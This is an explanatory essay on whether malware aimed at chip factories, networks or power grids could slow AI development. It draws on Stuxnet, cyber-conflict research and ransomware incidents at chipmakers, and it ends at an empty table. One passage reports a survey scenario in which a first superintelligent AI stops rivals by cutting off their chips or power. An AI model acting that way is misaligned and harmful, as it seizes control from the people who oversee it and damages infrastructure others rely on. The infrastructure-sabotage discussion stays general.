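# Could malware aimed at chip factories, the internet or the power supply hold back AI development?

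## What is the idea, and where does it come from?

Developing artificial intelligence takes computer chips, networks to connect them, and a lot of electricity. Computers help run chip factories, networks and the power grid, and malware, which is software written to harm or misuse a computer system, can disrupt those computers. The idea is that malware could hold back AI development by stopping one of the three.

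In one sentence of *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, a survey of ways to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) suggested that a virus could destroy chip factories, shut down the internet or cut electricity. Their model for such future "high-tech methods" of halting AI was Stuxnet, the malware that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. They did not explain how a virus would do this or estimate how long it would delay AI development.

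### The 2019 survey

The survey begins by criticizing most AI safety proposals for being local, meaning that they deal with one AI system, either by giving it good values or by confining it so that it cannot act on the outside world. A global solution has to cover every AI that anyone might build. Turchin and colleagues argue that a local solution cannot determine the course of history unless it somehow spreads, because one laboratory's precautions do not make other laboratories careful.

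They sort global solutions by how many advanced AIs end up existing. There might be none, one that prevents the creation of any others, or many that police each other. In a fourth group, humans become part of the AI system themselves. The virus belongs with the "no AI" solutions, alongside international bans, heavy regulation and war.

One approach in that group is to limit access to a scarce input that AI needs. The survey lists supercomputers, programmers, knowledge of how to build AI, semiconductor fabrication plants, internet access and electricity. A fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Turchin and colleagues considered fabs the rarest item on the list. They counted about 200 in the world, each costing billions of dollars, and reasoned that there would be no new computers if all of them closed. The supply for AI is even narrower.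 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that one company, TSMC, does about 90% of the world's most advanced chip fabrication.

Before the 2019 survey, the pseudonymous writer gwern made a similar argument in a 2012 essay about brain emulation, the hypothetical copying of a human brain into software. Gwern argued that global regulation of fabs could delay emulation, because it would need enormous computing power and therefore ever more advanced fabs, which are expensive and exposed to pressure from governments. Both this regulation and the restrictions in the 2019 survey would need a global authority to impose them, but malware would not. That is presumably why the survey lists the virus in its next part, on destruction, after nuclear strikes on AI research centres and electromagnetic pulses that would burn out unshielded electronics.

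Turchin and colleagues did not recommend any of this. They called the destructive options they had just discussed "impractical and morally unacceptable". That verdict comes before the sentence about the virus and, strictly read, does not cover it, but near the end of the survey they rejected the whole "no AI" group. They considered these options unethical because the world would lose the benefits of AI, and ineffective because the pressure to build it is so strong. They also doubted that destruction would stop AI permanently. Even after a pulse attack that wrecked industry, a civilisation that recovered could build AI again, and "the problem would probably appear again".

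They thought closing chip factories would have a "rather indirect" effect, since enough computers to create AI might already exist, especially given all the graphics cards in circulation. An earlier draft, Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, called it "likely" that enough computers existed. The published version changes this to "possible" and adds that the existing chips are not in the right configuration.

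The draft also withholds further ideas for halting AI, so as not to help "the worst form of Luddite terrorists". The published version says only that these ideas are outside the paper's scope. The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machinery in the 1810s, and the survey uses the word for anyone who would destroy technology to stop it.

None of this is a worked-out proposal. The journal published the peer-review record alongside the paper by Turchin and colleagues. In it, one anonymous referee complained that the text mainly surveyed other people's work. Another was uneasy about how much the paper assumed, including that the wider world would carry on much as before. The sentence about the virus is best read as an entry in a list, one that nobody had yet checked.

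### Viruses, worms and the computers that run machines

The survey uses "virus" loosely, as most people do. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines malware as any software or firmware intended to carry out an unauthorised process that harms a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A virus is malware that copies itself into other programs and, according to NIST, cannot run until someone runs the program that carries it. A worm is a complete program that runs and spreads by itself. In favourable conditions, a single worm can infect thousands of machines within minutes, according to an overview from the engineering association IEEE. Security researchers usually class Stuxnet as a worm. The difference matters because a program that spreads unaided may also reach places its makers never intended.

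The effect of malware also depends on which computers it reaches. An office network holds email and accounts. Operational technology (OT) consists of computers that monitor or control physical equipment, and NIST includes industrial control systems and building automation in the term. The tools in a fab and the breakers in an electrical substation depend on OT. Malware confined to the office network can still stop a business, for instance if managers shut the plant as a precaution, but "destroying" a fab in the survey's sense would mean physically damaging it.

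### Three inputs, three timescales

People in the field call the processing power available for AI "compute". Its largest single use is often a training run, the weeks or months of continuous computation that produce an AI model. Compute depends on electricity, networks and new chips, but shortages of these would take very different amounts of time to have an effect.

AI computation depends on electricity from second to second. In a large training run, tens or hundreds of thousands of chips each compute their share of a step, then exchange results before the next step begins. This makes their demand for power swing sharply. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that a large cluster may shed 80 to 95% of its electrical load in a fraction of a second, every few seconds in normal operation. If the power supply fails, computation stops as soon as any backup runs out. Data centres have traditionally kept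 batteries and generators as backup, but AI chips may not have it. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that a sufficiently reliable grid connection lets the company leave out the usual backup for these chips, which saves money and construction time.

AI development depends on some networks more than others. The links between the chips in a training run are as critical as the power. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, says in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that if any part of the process is slow, the rest of the chips sit idle. Increasingly, those links run between cities as well as inside buildings. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) describes training across several data centres as "becoming more commonplace", because power and permits limit how large one site can grow, and gives Google's Gemini as an example.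 Microsoft, however, connects its distant sites with dedicated fibre-optic cable, so their traffic does not compete with anyone else's.

The proposal in the 2019 survey was to shut down the public internet. Researchers use it to reach their machines and to fetch code and data, and customers use it to reach finished models. An hour's outage would be a nuisance, but an outage of several days would delay a lot of work. A training run might still continue if it was on a private network and already had its data.

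The supply of new chips affects AI development over quarters or years. Epoch AI estimates that a fab makes the logic die, the part of an AI chip that does the computing, about 16 weeks before the finished product ships. Packaging the die with its memory comes about eight weeks before shipment. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses a reference case of one quarter between sale and operation, though one cloud company had cut its own installation time to weeks by late 2025. A fab that stopped today would therefore leave a gap in working compute some five to seven months from now. A week's stoppage would lose roughly a week's output of chips, or more if it ruined the wafers in progress.

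The survey's doubt about existing computers looks stronger now than it did in 2019. According to the same analysis, by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, and perhaps 16 million of those were running. The five AI developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's total between them. Closing every fab tomorrow would therefore leave a huge stock of purpose-built AI hardware in place, whereas the survey mentioned only graphics cards in the wrong configuration. Epoch AI also points out that companies can go on researching and training new models with a fixed amount of compute. But the stock tripled during 2025, and an industry used to growth on that scale would be affected by the loss of new chips even if every existing one kept working.

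### Who might cause a disruption

The survey leaves open who would release the virus, and the answer changes what counts as success.

Most recent writing on sabotage is about a state that wants to slow a rival's AI but not its own. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes that states deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage one another's projects, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar scenario in which such threats keep AI progress slow, whether or not anyone carries them out. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes it as plausible that states will come to treat data centres that train and serve military AI as targets, much as Cold War planners kept lists of airfields and missile silos. It includes cyber operations among the threats.

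A group that wanted to stop AI altogether would have a harder job, because it would have to affect every country at once, and it would probably have fewer resources. In 2012 gwern judged cutting-edge fabs vulnerable to states but not to terrorists. Turchin and colleagues worried that groups that want to stop AI would be subject to the "unilateralist's curse", an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If many people share a goal and any of them can act alone, the decision effectively belongs to whoever is most convinced that drastic action is justified, even if nearly everyone else thinks it is a terrible idea.

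Criminals who attack chip companies for money aren't trying to slow AI, so any delay they cause is a side effect. Their usual tool is ransomware, malware that locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. Chip companies are attractive targets because they are rich and lose money every hour that production is stopped. Extortionists also have some reason to let victims recover, because victims won't pay if they don't expect payment to restore their data.

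Accidents are also relevant because they show what a disruption does. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia in July 2024 made about 1.5 gigawatts of data-centre load drop off the grid within seconds. The body that oversees grid reliability in North America compared it to the sudden loss of a large nuclear plant.

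The last candidate is an AI system acting on its own. One of the survey's four groups consists of scenarios in which the first superintelligent system stops anyone from building a second, perhaps by cutting off competitors' chips or power. The survey also describes malware that slows AI by a political route, without needing to attack chip factories. Turchin and colleagues imagined epidemics of computer viruses with elements of machine learning, each stronger than the last, that frighten governments into regulating AI. In their most extreme example, such a virus hacks hundreds of airliners and crashes them into nuclear power plants, after which a global ban on advanced AI "might be possible".

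### What would have to be true

The idea's plausibility depends on whether malware can do the damage, whether the damage lasts, and whether it slows AI in particular or everything else too.

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. Malware might black out a city but delay an AI company by only an afternoon, if the power comes back and the training run resumes from a recent saved copy. A stoppage at a fab might last for weeks but prevent the production of only a few chips compared with the number already installed. Even large and lasting damage could fail to hold back AI development overall if it fell on one country, since developers elsewhere would carry on and might take the lead. The survey raises this objection to local solutions, and it applies equally to local sabotage.

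Turchin and colleagues observed that the global recession of 2008 had no measurable effect on the speed of AI development, and they thought that only an economic collapse big enough to disrupt world trade would slow it much. A blackout or internet shutdown wide enough to stop AI work everywhere would come close to such a collapse, and it would also shut down hospitals and water systems.

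## How does malware damage physical equipment, and why is that hard?

When a cyberattack is reported to have "shut down" a plant, very different things can have happened. The mildest is a precautionary shutdown, in which managers stop the plant because they can't tell how far an infection has spread or can't do business without their office computers. Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, did this in May 2021 after criminals hit its business network with ransomware. The pipeline was undamaged, and the company began to restart it after about five days.

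A loss of control is more serious. The malware reaches the operational technology, and the machines halt because the computers that direct them have failed. Engineers have to clean, reload or replace those computers, but the machines themselves are undamaged. The worst outcome is physical damage, when a computer drives a machine in a way that breaks it. Repairing or replacing the machine may take far longer than restoring software.

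Each of these should be rarer than the one before. Office computers run the same few programs everywhere and most are connected to the internet, so a criminal can use one tool against thousands of companies. Control computers are more varied, and many plants keep them off the internet. An intruder who reaches them may be able to stop production with a crude attack, since much industrial equipment is built to stop when its controls fail. That design makes it harder to damage the equipment, because a machine has to keep running incorrectly for long enough to break.

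### What stands in the way of damage

Many plants have safety systems that work separately from the main controls and shut equipment down when a reading goes out of range. Staff may also notice a strange noise or a wrong gauge, and at some plants they can switch to manual control, as Ukrainian grid operators did after malware caused a blackout in 2015. Malware meant to break something therefore has to deceive the safety systems and the staff or act before they respond.

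The malware also has to suit the particular plant. Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, explains in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) that breaking into the computers that control a machine does not show an intruder how the machine will respond. Predicting that takes knowledge of the physical process. Engineers pass much of this knowledge to each other without writing it down, so an attacker could copy every file in the plant and still lack it. Slayton concludes that getting it requires human spies on the ground, which is expensive and risky.

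Well-documented cases of physical damage are scarce, and some famous ones are doubtful. The political scientist Jon Lindsay examined several in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), including the story that the CIA planted faulty software that blew up a Siberian pipeline in 1982. Lindsay notes that another scholar, Thomas Rid, found little to corroborate it, though such an explosion should have had plenty of witnesses. Some people also blamed hackers for blackouts in Brazil in 2007 and 2009, but no evidence emerged, and there were simpler explanations. Germany's federal cybersecurity office did report in 2014 that intruders at a steelworks had caused failures that prevented the proper shutdown of a blast furnace and did massive damage, but it never named the plant. Stuxnet is by far the case researchers know best, and Lindsay calls it the first computer attack known to have caused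 physical damage across international borders.

### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet malware targeted centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. These cylinders spin uranium gas at very high speed to concentrate the isotope used in reactors and bombs. Stuxnet interfered with the controllers that set the speed of the motors, and hid this from the operators. Slayton, like most researchers, attributes Stuxnet to the United States and Israel.

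Whoever wrote Stuxnet knew a great deal about the Natanz plant. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) compares the code with what outsiders knew of Iran's standard centrifuge, the IR-1. The code contained a normal running speed that almost exactly matched the IR-1's, and a maximum speed close to the one at which its rotor would fly apart. Stuxnet also checked for particular makes of the equipment that drives the motors. Even the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited Natanz regularly, did not know which makes the plant used.

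The preparation took years. An earlier version of Stuxnet was apparently active by late 2007, according to *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), from the Institute for Science and International Security, where Albright and colleagues also worked. Unlike the later version, it secretly closed valves, and only in six of the 18 groups of centrifuges in a section of the plant. The institute could not say why the attackers left the other twelve alone, but suggested that limiting the attack could have damaged many machines without destroying so many that the operators became suspicious.

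The later version may have taken additional months to reach the control systems at Natanz. These had no internet connection, so someone had to carry the malware in by hand, and Albright and colleagues thought that staff may have done so without knowing.

They estimate that Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, a little over a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the recent peak. Officials close to the IAEA put normal failures of these IR-1 centrifuges at up to 10% a year, or nearly 900 machines at a plant this size. Stuxnet may therefore have caused about a year's worth of ordinary breakage in a few months.

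Even that figure is an inference, because inspectors counted machines and nobody outside Iran saw what had broken them. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the equipment Stuxnet looked for, and they considered whether a batch of badly made centrifuges could explain the losses. They also noted that independent safety systems might have limited the destruction. For example, each IR-1 had a vibration sensor that could trigger the removal of the gas before the machine crashed, and the security company Symantec found nothing in Stuxnet to block this. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted to problems with "a limited number" of centrifuges.

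### How long was the delay?

Slayton estimates that Stuxnet set Iran's nuclear programme back by less than three months. In early 2011 Albright's institute concluded, in a report quoted by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme at Natanz in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion. But the institute also said that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium kept growing on schedule. Output rose during the months when the machines were failing, though it stayed well below the level the centrifuges were designed for.

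Others doubt there was any setback. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, called the evidence of the worm's impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and argued that the worm may even have benefited Iran on balance. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, she reasoned that the attack made Iran guard its nuclear sites more carefully, while the rest of the world relaxed, believing the programme had suffered a major blow.

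Sceptics also cite the growth of Iran's stockpile. The Cato Institute, a US think tank, notes that Iran had 839 kilograms of low-enriched uranium in 2008 and 8,271 kilograms in 2013. This growth shows that Stuxnet did not cripple Iran's enrichment programme, but it cannot rule out a delay, because the stockpile might have grown faster without Stuxnet. Barzashka conceded this. The most reasonable reading seems to be a delay of a few months in 2010, though there may have been no delay.

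The delay was short partly because Natanz was unusually good at replacing centrifuges. Its operators expected breakages, and the plant's design let them swap machines quickly. Daily Alert, summarising a press report on the IAEA's files, describes hundreds of new machines arriving to replace those lost, even though sanctions barred Iran from buying nuclear equipment. A plant with few spares and a long wait for new machines would have lost more time if the same proportion had broken, so the delay at Natanz is not a good guide to every other target.

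### The escape

In June 2010 an antivirus company in Belarus found Stuxnet, which had spread, apparently by accident, far beyond Natanz. It was built to act only where it found specific equipment, so it did not wreck factories around the world. *Stuxnet And Its Hidden Lessons On the Ethics Of Cyberweapons* (Singer, 2015) describes it as highly targeted despite its global reach.

The attackers lost their secrecy when the malware escaped. Once security companies had a copy, they could take it apart, publish what it did and help its victims remove it. A missile design remains usable after the enemy has seen it, but malware relies on flaws that the victim can fix once they are known.

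### Speed, intensity and control

This dependence on secrecy is the basis of an influential theory about why cyber operations so often disappoint the people who order them. Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) treats hacking as a form of subversion, like placing a spy in an institution. The attacker has to find weaknesses in a system that somebody else designed, get in and stay in unnoticed, and then make the system do something it was not meant to do. If the victim finds out too early, the operation usually fails.

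Maschmeyer measures an operation by three variables. Speed is the time from the start of work until the operation has an effect. Intensity combines the severity of the harm to each target with the number of targets. Control covers both the attacker's hold on the system and their ability to determine the effects.

According to the theory, a gain in one of these tends to cause losses in the other two. Working faster leaves less time to study the target, so attackers make more mistakes and are more likely to be discovered. A more intense effect requires deeper access or access to more systems, and each additional system gives someone another chance to notice. Better control takes more time studying the target and often means attacking fewer targets. At best, an attacker can maximise two of the three. Maschmeyer allows for exceptions, which he calls "unicorn" scenarios, when the hackers are both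 exceptionally skilled and lucky.

Stuxnet fits the theory quite well. Its makers gave up speed almost entirely, taking five years to develop it by Maschmeyer's estimate. In return, they got physical destruction, which very few operations have achieved, and precise control over which machines were affected. But they broke perhaps a tenth of the centrifuges, though they may have held back to avoid suspicion, and they lost control of where the worm spread.

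Maschmeyer uses Stuxnet to illustrate his theory, so it isn't an independent test. To test the theory, he chose five operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017 that researchers attribute to Russian-sponsored hackers. One cut electricity after 19 months of work, and Ukraine undid the effects within six hours. Another did so after 31 months, and Ukraine undid the effects within 75 minutes. NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017, took only six months and had the largest scale of the five. These cases support the theory, but five is a small number. The theory is also hard to refute, because its claims are only about what "tends" to happen and any spectacular success could count as a rare exception, or "unicorn".

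Speed matters most for AI. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, adds that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and more urgent. If a government suddenly decided that a rival was a year away from superintelligence, something like Stuxnet would come too late unless the government had begun preparing long before. But a plan drawn up five years ago for a particular data centre would probably be useless today, because almost none of the AI chips now running existed then. Chip factories keep their equipment for longer.

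### Who can afford it?

Lindsay thought Stuxnet was evidence that cyber weapons, if they shifted power at all, gave a little more of it to states that were already strong. Turning access to a computer into a working weapon was so complex that it made attack harder, and defence more feasible, than people generally assumed. He was arguing against what he called the Cyber Revolution thesis, which holds that the internet gives weak actors an advantage over strong ones, that attack is getting easier and defence harder, and that anonymity undermines deterrence. His argument counts against a small group's chances of stopping AI with a virus. Stuxnet is the one operation known to have broken a large number of machines in a well-guarded plant, and it was probably the work of two of the world's most capable intelligence powers, against a weaker country.

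Slayton accepts that complex software favours attackers to some extent, because it contains more flaws than defenders can find and fix, but she argues that this advantage shrinks when the goal is a physical effect. She estimates that Stuxnet cost the United States and Israel far more than it cost Iran. Most of the money on both sides went on skilled people, including hackers, system administrators and nuclear engineers.

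Such estimates are rough. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that published costs for offensive operations differ by a factor of a million. Even if Slayton is right about who paid more, that may not have mattered to the attackers. By her own account, both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme far more than what either spent on Stuxnet, and she warns that a determined adversary may be willing to pay. States that feared a rival's superintelligence as much as proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction expect would surely be determined.

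### The case for taking such attacks seriously

One can accept all this evidence and still think that sabotage could hold back a rival's AI. Much of the pessimism comes from people who ask whether cyber operations can win wars or force a government to give in. Slowing a technical programme is a more modest aim. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, point out that a battlefield operation has to work at a set time and be repeatable, whereas Stuxnet did not need to destroy any specific centrifuge on any specific day. A state that started early and only wanted to delay its rival by a few months could give up speed, the easiest of the three goals in Maschmeyer's trilemma to sacrifice.

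It could also make many attempts. Lindsay later came to see Stuxnet as part of a set of campaigns that ran for two decades, according to a talk announcement from the Hertie School, a university in Berlin. If that is right, the three months that Slayton attributes to Stuxnet may understate what a sustained effort can do.

Sabotage can also work without breaking a machine. Malware that corrupts an engineer's calculations could waste months of work without triggering any safety system. In 2026 the security company SentinelLabs described fast16, sabotage malware that dates from 2005, before Stuxnet. SecurityWeek reports that its possible targets included three engineering and simulation programs, one of which Iran has reportedly used in nuclear weapons work.

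Bahrami and colleagues go further and argue that attacks were limited by how many targets a human team could study, how many attack programs it could write and how many campaigns it could run at once. They expect AI to remove those limits. They propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. If new attacks arrive faster than the victim can repair the effects of the last one, even reversible damage becomes permanent in practice.

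This is the strongest reason to doubt that the next twenty years will look like the last twenty, but it applies more to halting equipment than to breaking it. Automation can multiply attempts to knock out control computers, but it is less clear how it would supply the unwritten knowledge that only a plant's engineers have. Without that knowledge, an attacker may cause many stoppages but break very little machinery.

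## What has malware done to chip factories?

Malware has stopped production at several chip companies, including TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The stoppages lasted days or, at worst, weeks, and no public report describes malware physically damaging a chip factory. Explosions, fires and power cuts have closed factories for longer. Comparing them with the malware cases gives some idea of what it would take to keep a factory shut for months.

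### How a fab works

A fab builds chips in layers on a silicon wafer, usually 30 centimetres across. For each layer, machines deposit a film, project a pattern onto it with light, etch away the unwanted parts, and clean and measure the result. Making an advanced chip takes many hundreds of steps over around three months.

People rarely touch the wafers. Automatic vehicles on ceiling rails carry them between machines in sealed boxes, typically 25 to a box, while software tracks each box and controls what each machine does to the wafers inside. If the computers running that software fail, the fab can't make much, even if its machines still work.

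A sudden stop can also damage unfinished wafers. A machine that halts partway through a step may ruin the wafers inside it, and some steps have to follow the previous one within hours, before the wafer's exposed surface degrades. Other wafers can wait in their boxes until production resumes.

The loss therefore depends on how many wafers survive. Suppose a fab stops for D days, normally takes T days to finish a wafer, and has to scrap a fraction f of the wafers in progress. Ignoring the time it needs to return to full production, it loses at most about D + f × T days of output. If T is 90 days, the fab loses three days of output in a three-day stop that ruins no wafers, and up to twelve if the stop ruins a tenth of them. If it had to scrap every unfinished wafer, it would lose about three months of output on top of the stoppage, but it could then return to normal as long as its machines still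 worked.

### Few companies, several sites

Very few companies can do this work at the level needed for AI. TSMC has a roughly 90% share of the most advanced fabrication and also does most of the advanced packaging that joins an AI processor to its memory. That memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), is made of chips stacked on top of one another. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron produce nearly all of it, and SK hynix alone had more than half the market in 2025.

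TSMC has advanced fabs in several Taiwanese cities and has started production in Arizona, so a fire at one site would leave the others running. Distance gives less protection against malware, because a company's sites may share a network.

### The TSMC outbreak of August 2018

On the evening of 3 August 2018, TSMC staff connected a new machine to the company's network in Taiwan without first scanning it for malware. The machine had arrived infected with a variant of WannaCry, a worm that had infected hundreds of thousands of Windows computers worldwide in May 2017. The malware spread to production machines and other computers at TSMC's sites in Hsinchu, Taichung and Tainan.

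TSMC had about 80% of the affected tools working again by the afternoon of 5 August and recovered the rest the next day (TSMC, 2018). The Liberty Times reported that the fabs making 7-nanometre chips, TSMC's most advanced at the time, took the longest to recover.

TSMC first estimated that the outbreak would reduce its revenue for the quarter by about 3%. A day later its chief executive, C. C. Wei, lowered this to no more than 2%, as Carrier Management (2018) reported. That meant a loss of up to $170 million, according to Caixin Global's *Taiwan Chipmaker Back Online After Outbreak of Suspected North Korean Virus* (2018). In its accounts, TSMC recorded a loss of NT$2.6 billion, or about US$85 million.

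TSMC had expected to make up the delayed shipments in the fourth quarter, but in October it announced that it had made up about 75% of them before the third quarter ended. Third-quarter revenue was $8.49 billion, according to Lincoln Daily News' *TSMC sees modest fourth quarter revenue growth, shrugs off trade war impact*. This beat the lowered forecast TSMC issued after the outbreak and fell within its original range of $8.45 to $8.55 billion.

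Strong demand for the new 7-nanometre chips contributed to the good result, so the outbreak may still have cost TSMC money. But 2% of a quarter's revenue is less than two days of sales. If TSMC made up three-quarters of that by the end of September, only about half a day of sales was still delayed.

The outbreak was an accident. Wei denied rumours of a targeted attack, an inside agent or sabotage with a USB stick, and blamed a failure to follow protocol. This variant of WannaCry didn't demand a ransom. In its annual report, TSMC attributed the outbreak to a mistake by its own staff and to firewalls that failed to contain the worm. It then introduced an automated system to stop anyone from installing an unprotected tool, and the industry later wrote security standards for new fab equipment.

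This case is alarming because a worm more than a year old, written by people with no interest in chipmaking, could interrupt production in three cities at the world's most important chipmaker. Stopping a fab evidently doesn't take the years of study that went into Stuxnet. But the worm did no lasting damage to the machines, and TSMC recovered by cleaning up the computers over a weekend and a Monday.

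Ordinary production problems can cost more than malware. In January 2019 TSMC discovered that a bad batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical used to print patterns, had contaminated wafers at one of its fabs. The company expected to lose about NT$6.1 billion, more than twice the cost of the outbreak.

### Ransomware at chipmakers and their suppliers

Criminals have also stopped fabs, though not the ones that matter most to AI. X-FAB makes analogue chips and sensors, mainly for cars, industry and medical equipment, using processes decades behind those for AI chips. After a ransomware attack on 5 July 2020, X-FAB halted all its computer systems and, as an extra precaution, production at all six of its factories (X-FAB, 2020).

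The first factory restarted by 13 July, and X-FAB expected the others to follow within a week. The company had planned two-week shutdowns later that summer to save money during the pandemic, and it brought them forward. After a detailed check, it didn't expect the sudden stop to have damaged any unfinished wafers. In late August, X-FAB reported that every site was running again and that it expected no loss of revenue in the third quarter, because demand was low and its factories had spare capacity.

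The most expensive ransomware attack in the chip industry's supply chain seems to be the one on MKS Instruments, which makes vacuum equipment, lasers and other components for the machines that fabs use. The ransomware, which the company found in its systems on 3 February 2023, never reached a fab. It affected the company's ability to process orders, ship products and service equipment in two of its three divisions, while the third carried on as normal (MKS Instruments, 2023).

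MKS expected the attack to cost it at least $200 million in revenue that quarter, out of about $1 billion, according to Manufacturing Dive. That is roughly 18 days of sales, proportionally far more than TSMC lost. Revenue for the quarter was $794 million, down from $1,085 million the quarter before, and sales to the semiconductor industry fell by almost 40%. By early May MKS had restored its operations and expected to recover most of the revenue by the end of June. Its direct costs for consultants, repairs and better security were only $7 million after recoveries.

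The disruption spread to at least one customer. Applied Materials, one of the largest makers of chipmaking machines, warned in February 2023 that a cyber incident at a supplier would reduce its own sales by $250 million in a quarter when it expected to sell about $6.4 billion. It didn't name the supplier, but BNN Bloomberg's *Applied Materials sales shortfall linked to cyberattack at MKS* identified it as MKS. Applied Materials expected to recover the revenue later. Its $250 million and MKS's $200 million shouldn't be added together, since a late MKS component could hold up a much more expensive Applied Materials machine.

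An attack like this delays new machines. Fabs can keep making chips with the equipment they already have unless they run short of spare parts, so any effect on chip supply comes later, through slower expansion.

Several more chip companies have reported attacks since then. In August 2024 Microchip Technology, an American chipmaker, isolated some systems after an intrusion, and its factories ran below normal levels, according to The Record's *Microchip Technology says operations disrupted by cyberattack*. In February 2026 ransomware struck Advantest, a leading maker of equipment for testing finished chips, including AI chips. Help Net Security's *Japanese chip-testing toolmaker Advantest suffers ransomware attack* (2026) reports that the company isolated the affected systems. A month later ransomware encrypted files at a Singapore subsidiary of the testing company Trio-Tech, according to The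 Record's *California-based semiconductor testing company reports ransomware attack to SEC* (2026).

Most of the other cases from 2026 involved stolen or leaked data and no reported loss of production. Hackers stole files from the American chipmaker Analog Devices in June, but the company kept operating, according to CyberInsider's *Analog Devices says hackers stole company files in June cyberattack* (2026). ThaiCERT's *Tata Electronics Confirms Cyberattack After World Leaks Claims Theft* (2026) reports that Tata Electronics, an Indian manufacturer, confirmed an attack the same month and said its operations were not affected.

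In November, hackers published personal data on TSMC employees and demanded three bitcoin. TSMC traced the leak to a cloud provider and told the press that its production systems were unaffected, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Hackerek törték fel a TSMC felhőszolgáltatóját* (2026). In December, a group claimed to have taken 55 gigabytes of data from Foxconn, a major supplier to Nvidia. Jones (2026) reports in *Foxconn confirms cyberattack following threat actor breach claim* that Foxconn saw no sign of encrypted systems and that operations remained normal.

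This pattern makes sense if the attackers want money, because they can demand payment for stolen data without stopping a factory. But nearly all these accounts come from the victims, who have reason to play down the damage. A large listed chipmaker would struggle to hide a halt of several weeks, because it would affect deliveries and revenue. A brief stoppage, or one at a company that publishes little, might never become public.

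### A shutdown without any damage

A company can lose days of production even if the malware never runs. The South Korean company LG Energy Solution is one of the world's largest makers of electric-vehicle batteries. Early on Sunday 6 December 2026, it detected an attack and shut down its networks at home and abroad to stop the attack from spreading. The shutdown halted production at all 15 of its factories.

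LG Energy Solution told South Korean media that later checks found the malware had not been activated, according to *Battery giant LG Energy Solution restarts some factories after cyberattack halts production* (Antoniuk, 2026). Its investigation had so far found no evidence that the hackers had gained control of any factory. Local media reported that the company suspected ransomware, but it had not publicly confirmed this.

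LG Energy Solution restarted each factory once it passed a security check. Lee (2026) reports in *LG Energy Solution shutdown exposes cyber risks of connected factories* that seven factories, all in the United States, were running again by Monday, and 13 by Tuesday morning. The brokerage Hanwha estimated that a complete three-day shutdown could disrupt up to 314.5 billion won ($238 million) of revenue. The real figure should be lower because most factories restarted sooner.

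Managers halted so much because they didn't yet know how far the attack had gone, and they could restart soon because they had nothing to repair. Chip companies might hesitate longer before stopping production, because doing so could ruin unfinished wafers. X-FAB apparently lost none when it stopped, but it used older and simpler processes, so an advanced fab might lose some.

### Explosions, power cuts and earthquakes

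On 14 October 2026 an explosion at Intel's Fab 28 in Kiryat Gat, Israel, killed two workers and injured a third. Globes' *Kiryat Gat explosion proves costly for Intel* (2026) reports that the neck of a gas cylinder blew up as workers unloaded the cylinder from a truck. The fab closed for about two weeks. At the end of October Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, expected production to restart within days, though he didn't guarantee it. The company was still working out which unfinished wafers it could use.

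Intel expects to lose about $600 million in revenue over two quarters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown*. X-FAB's factories were closed for about as long in 2020, but it expected no loss of revenue. Part of the difference is that Intel is a much bigger company, but X-FAB also had plenty of spare capacity, whereas *Intel silent on Israeli Fab 28 output after deadly blast* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the manufacturing process at Fab 28 as already short of capacity. The fabs that make AI chips are probably closer to Intel's position. The world's stock of AI chips tripled in a year, so these fabs can't have had many idle machines to help them catch up after a shutdown.

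Even a short power cut can disrupt a fab's production for weeks. In June 2019 the power failed for 13 minutes at flash-memory fabs in Yokkaichi, Japan, which Western Digital ran jointly with Toshiba's former memory business. Western Digital expected the plants to take until mid-July to return to normal. In February 2021 the local utility cut power to Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, because of a winter storm, and the fab took about six weeks to return to near-normal production.

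Earthquakes have done less harm than one might expect, at least to TSMC, which builds its factories to withstand them. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2024, the strongest in Taiwan for 25 years, the company had more than 70% of its tools working within ten hours and the rest within three days. TSMC lost about NT$3 billion after insurance, close to what it lost in the 2018 malware outbreak, though it was a far larger company by 2024.

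| Event | Cause | Time lost | Reported cost | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
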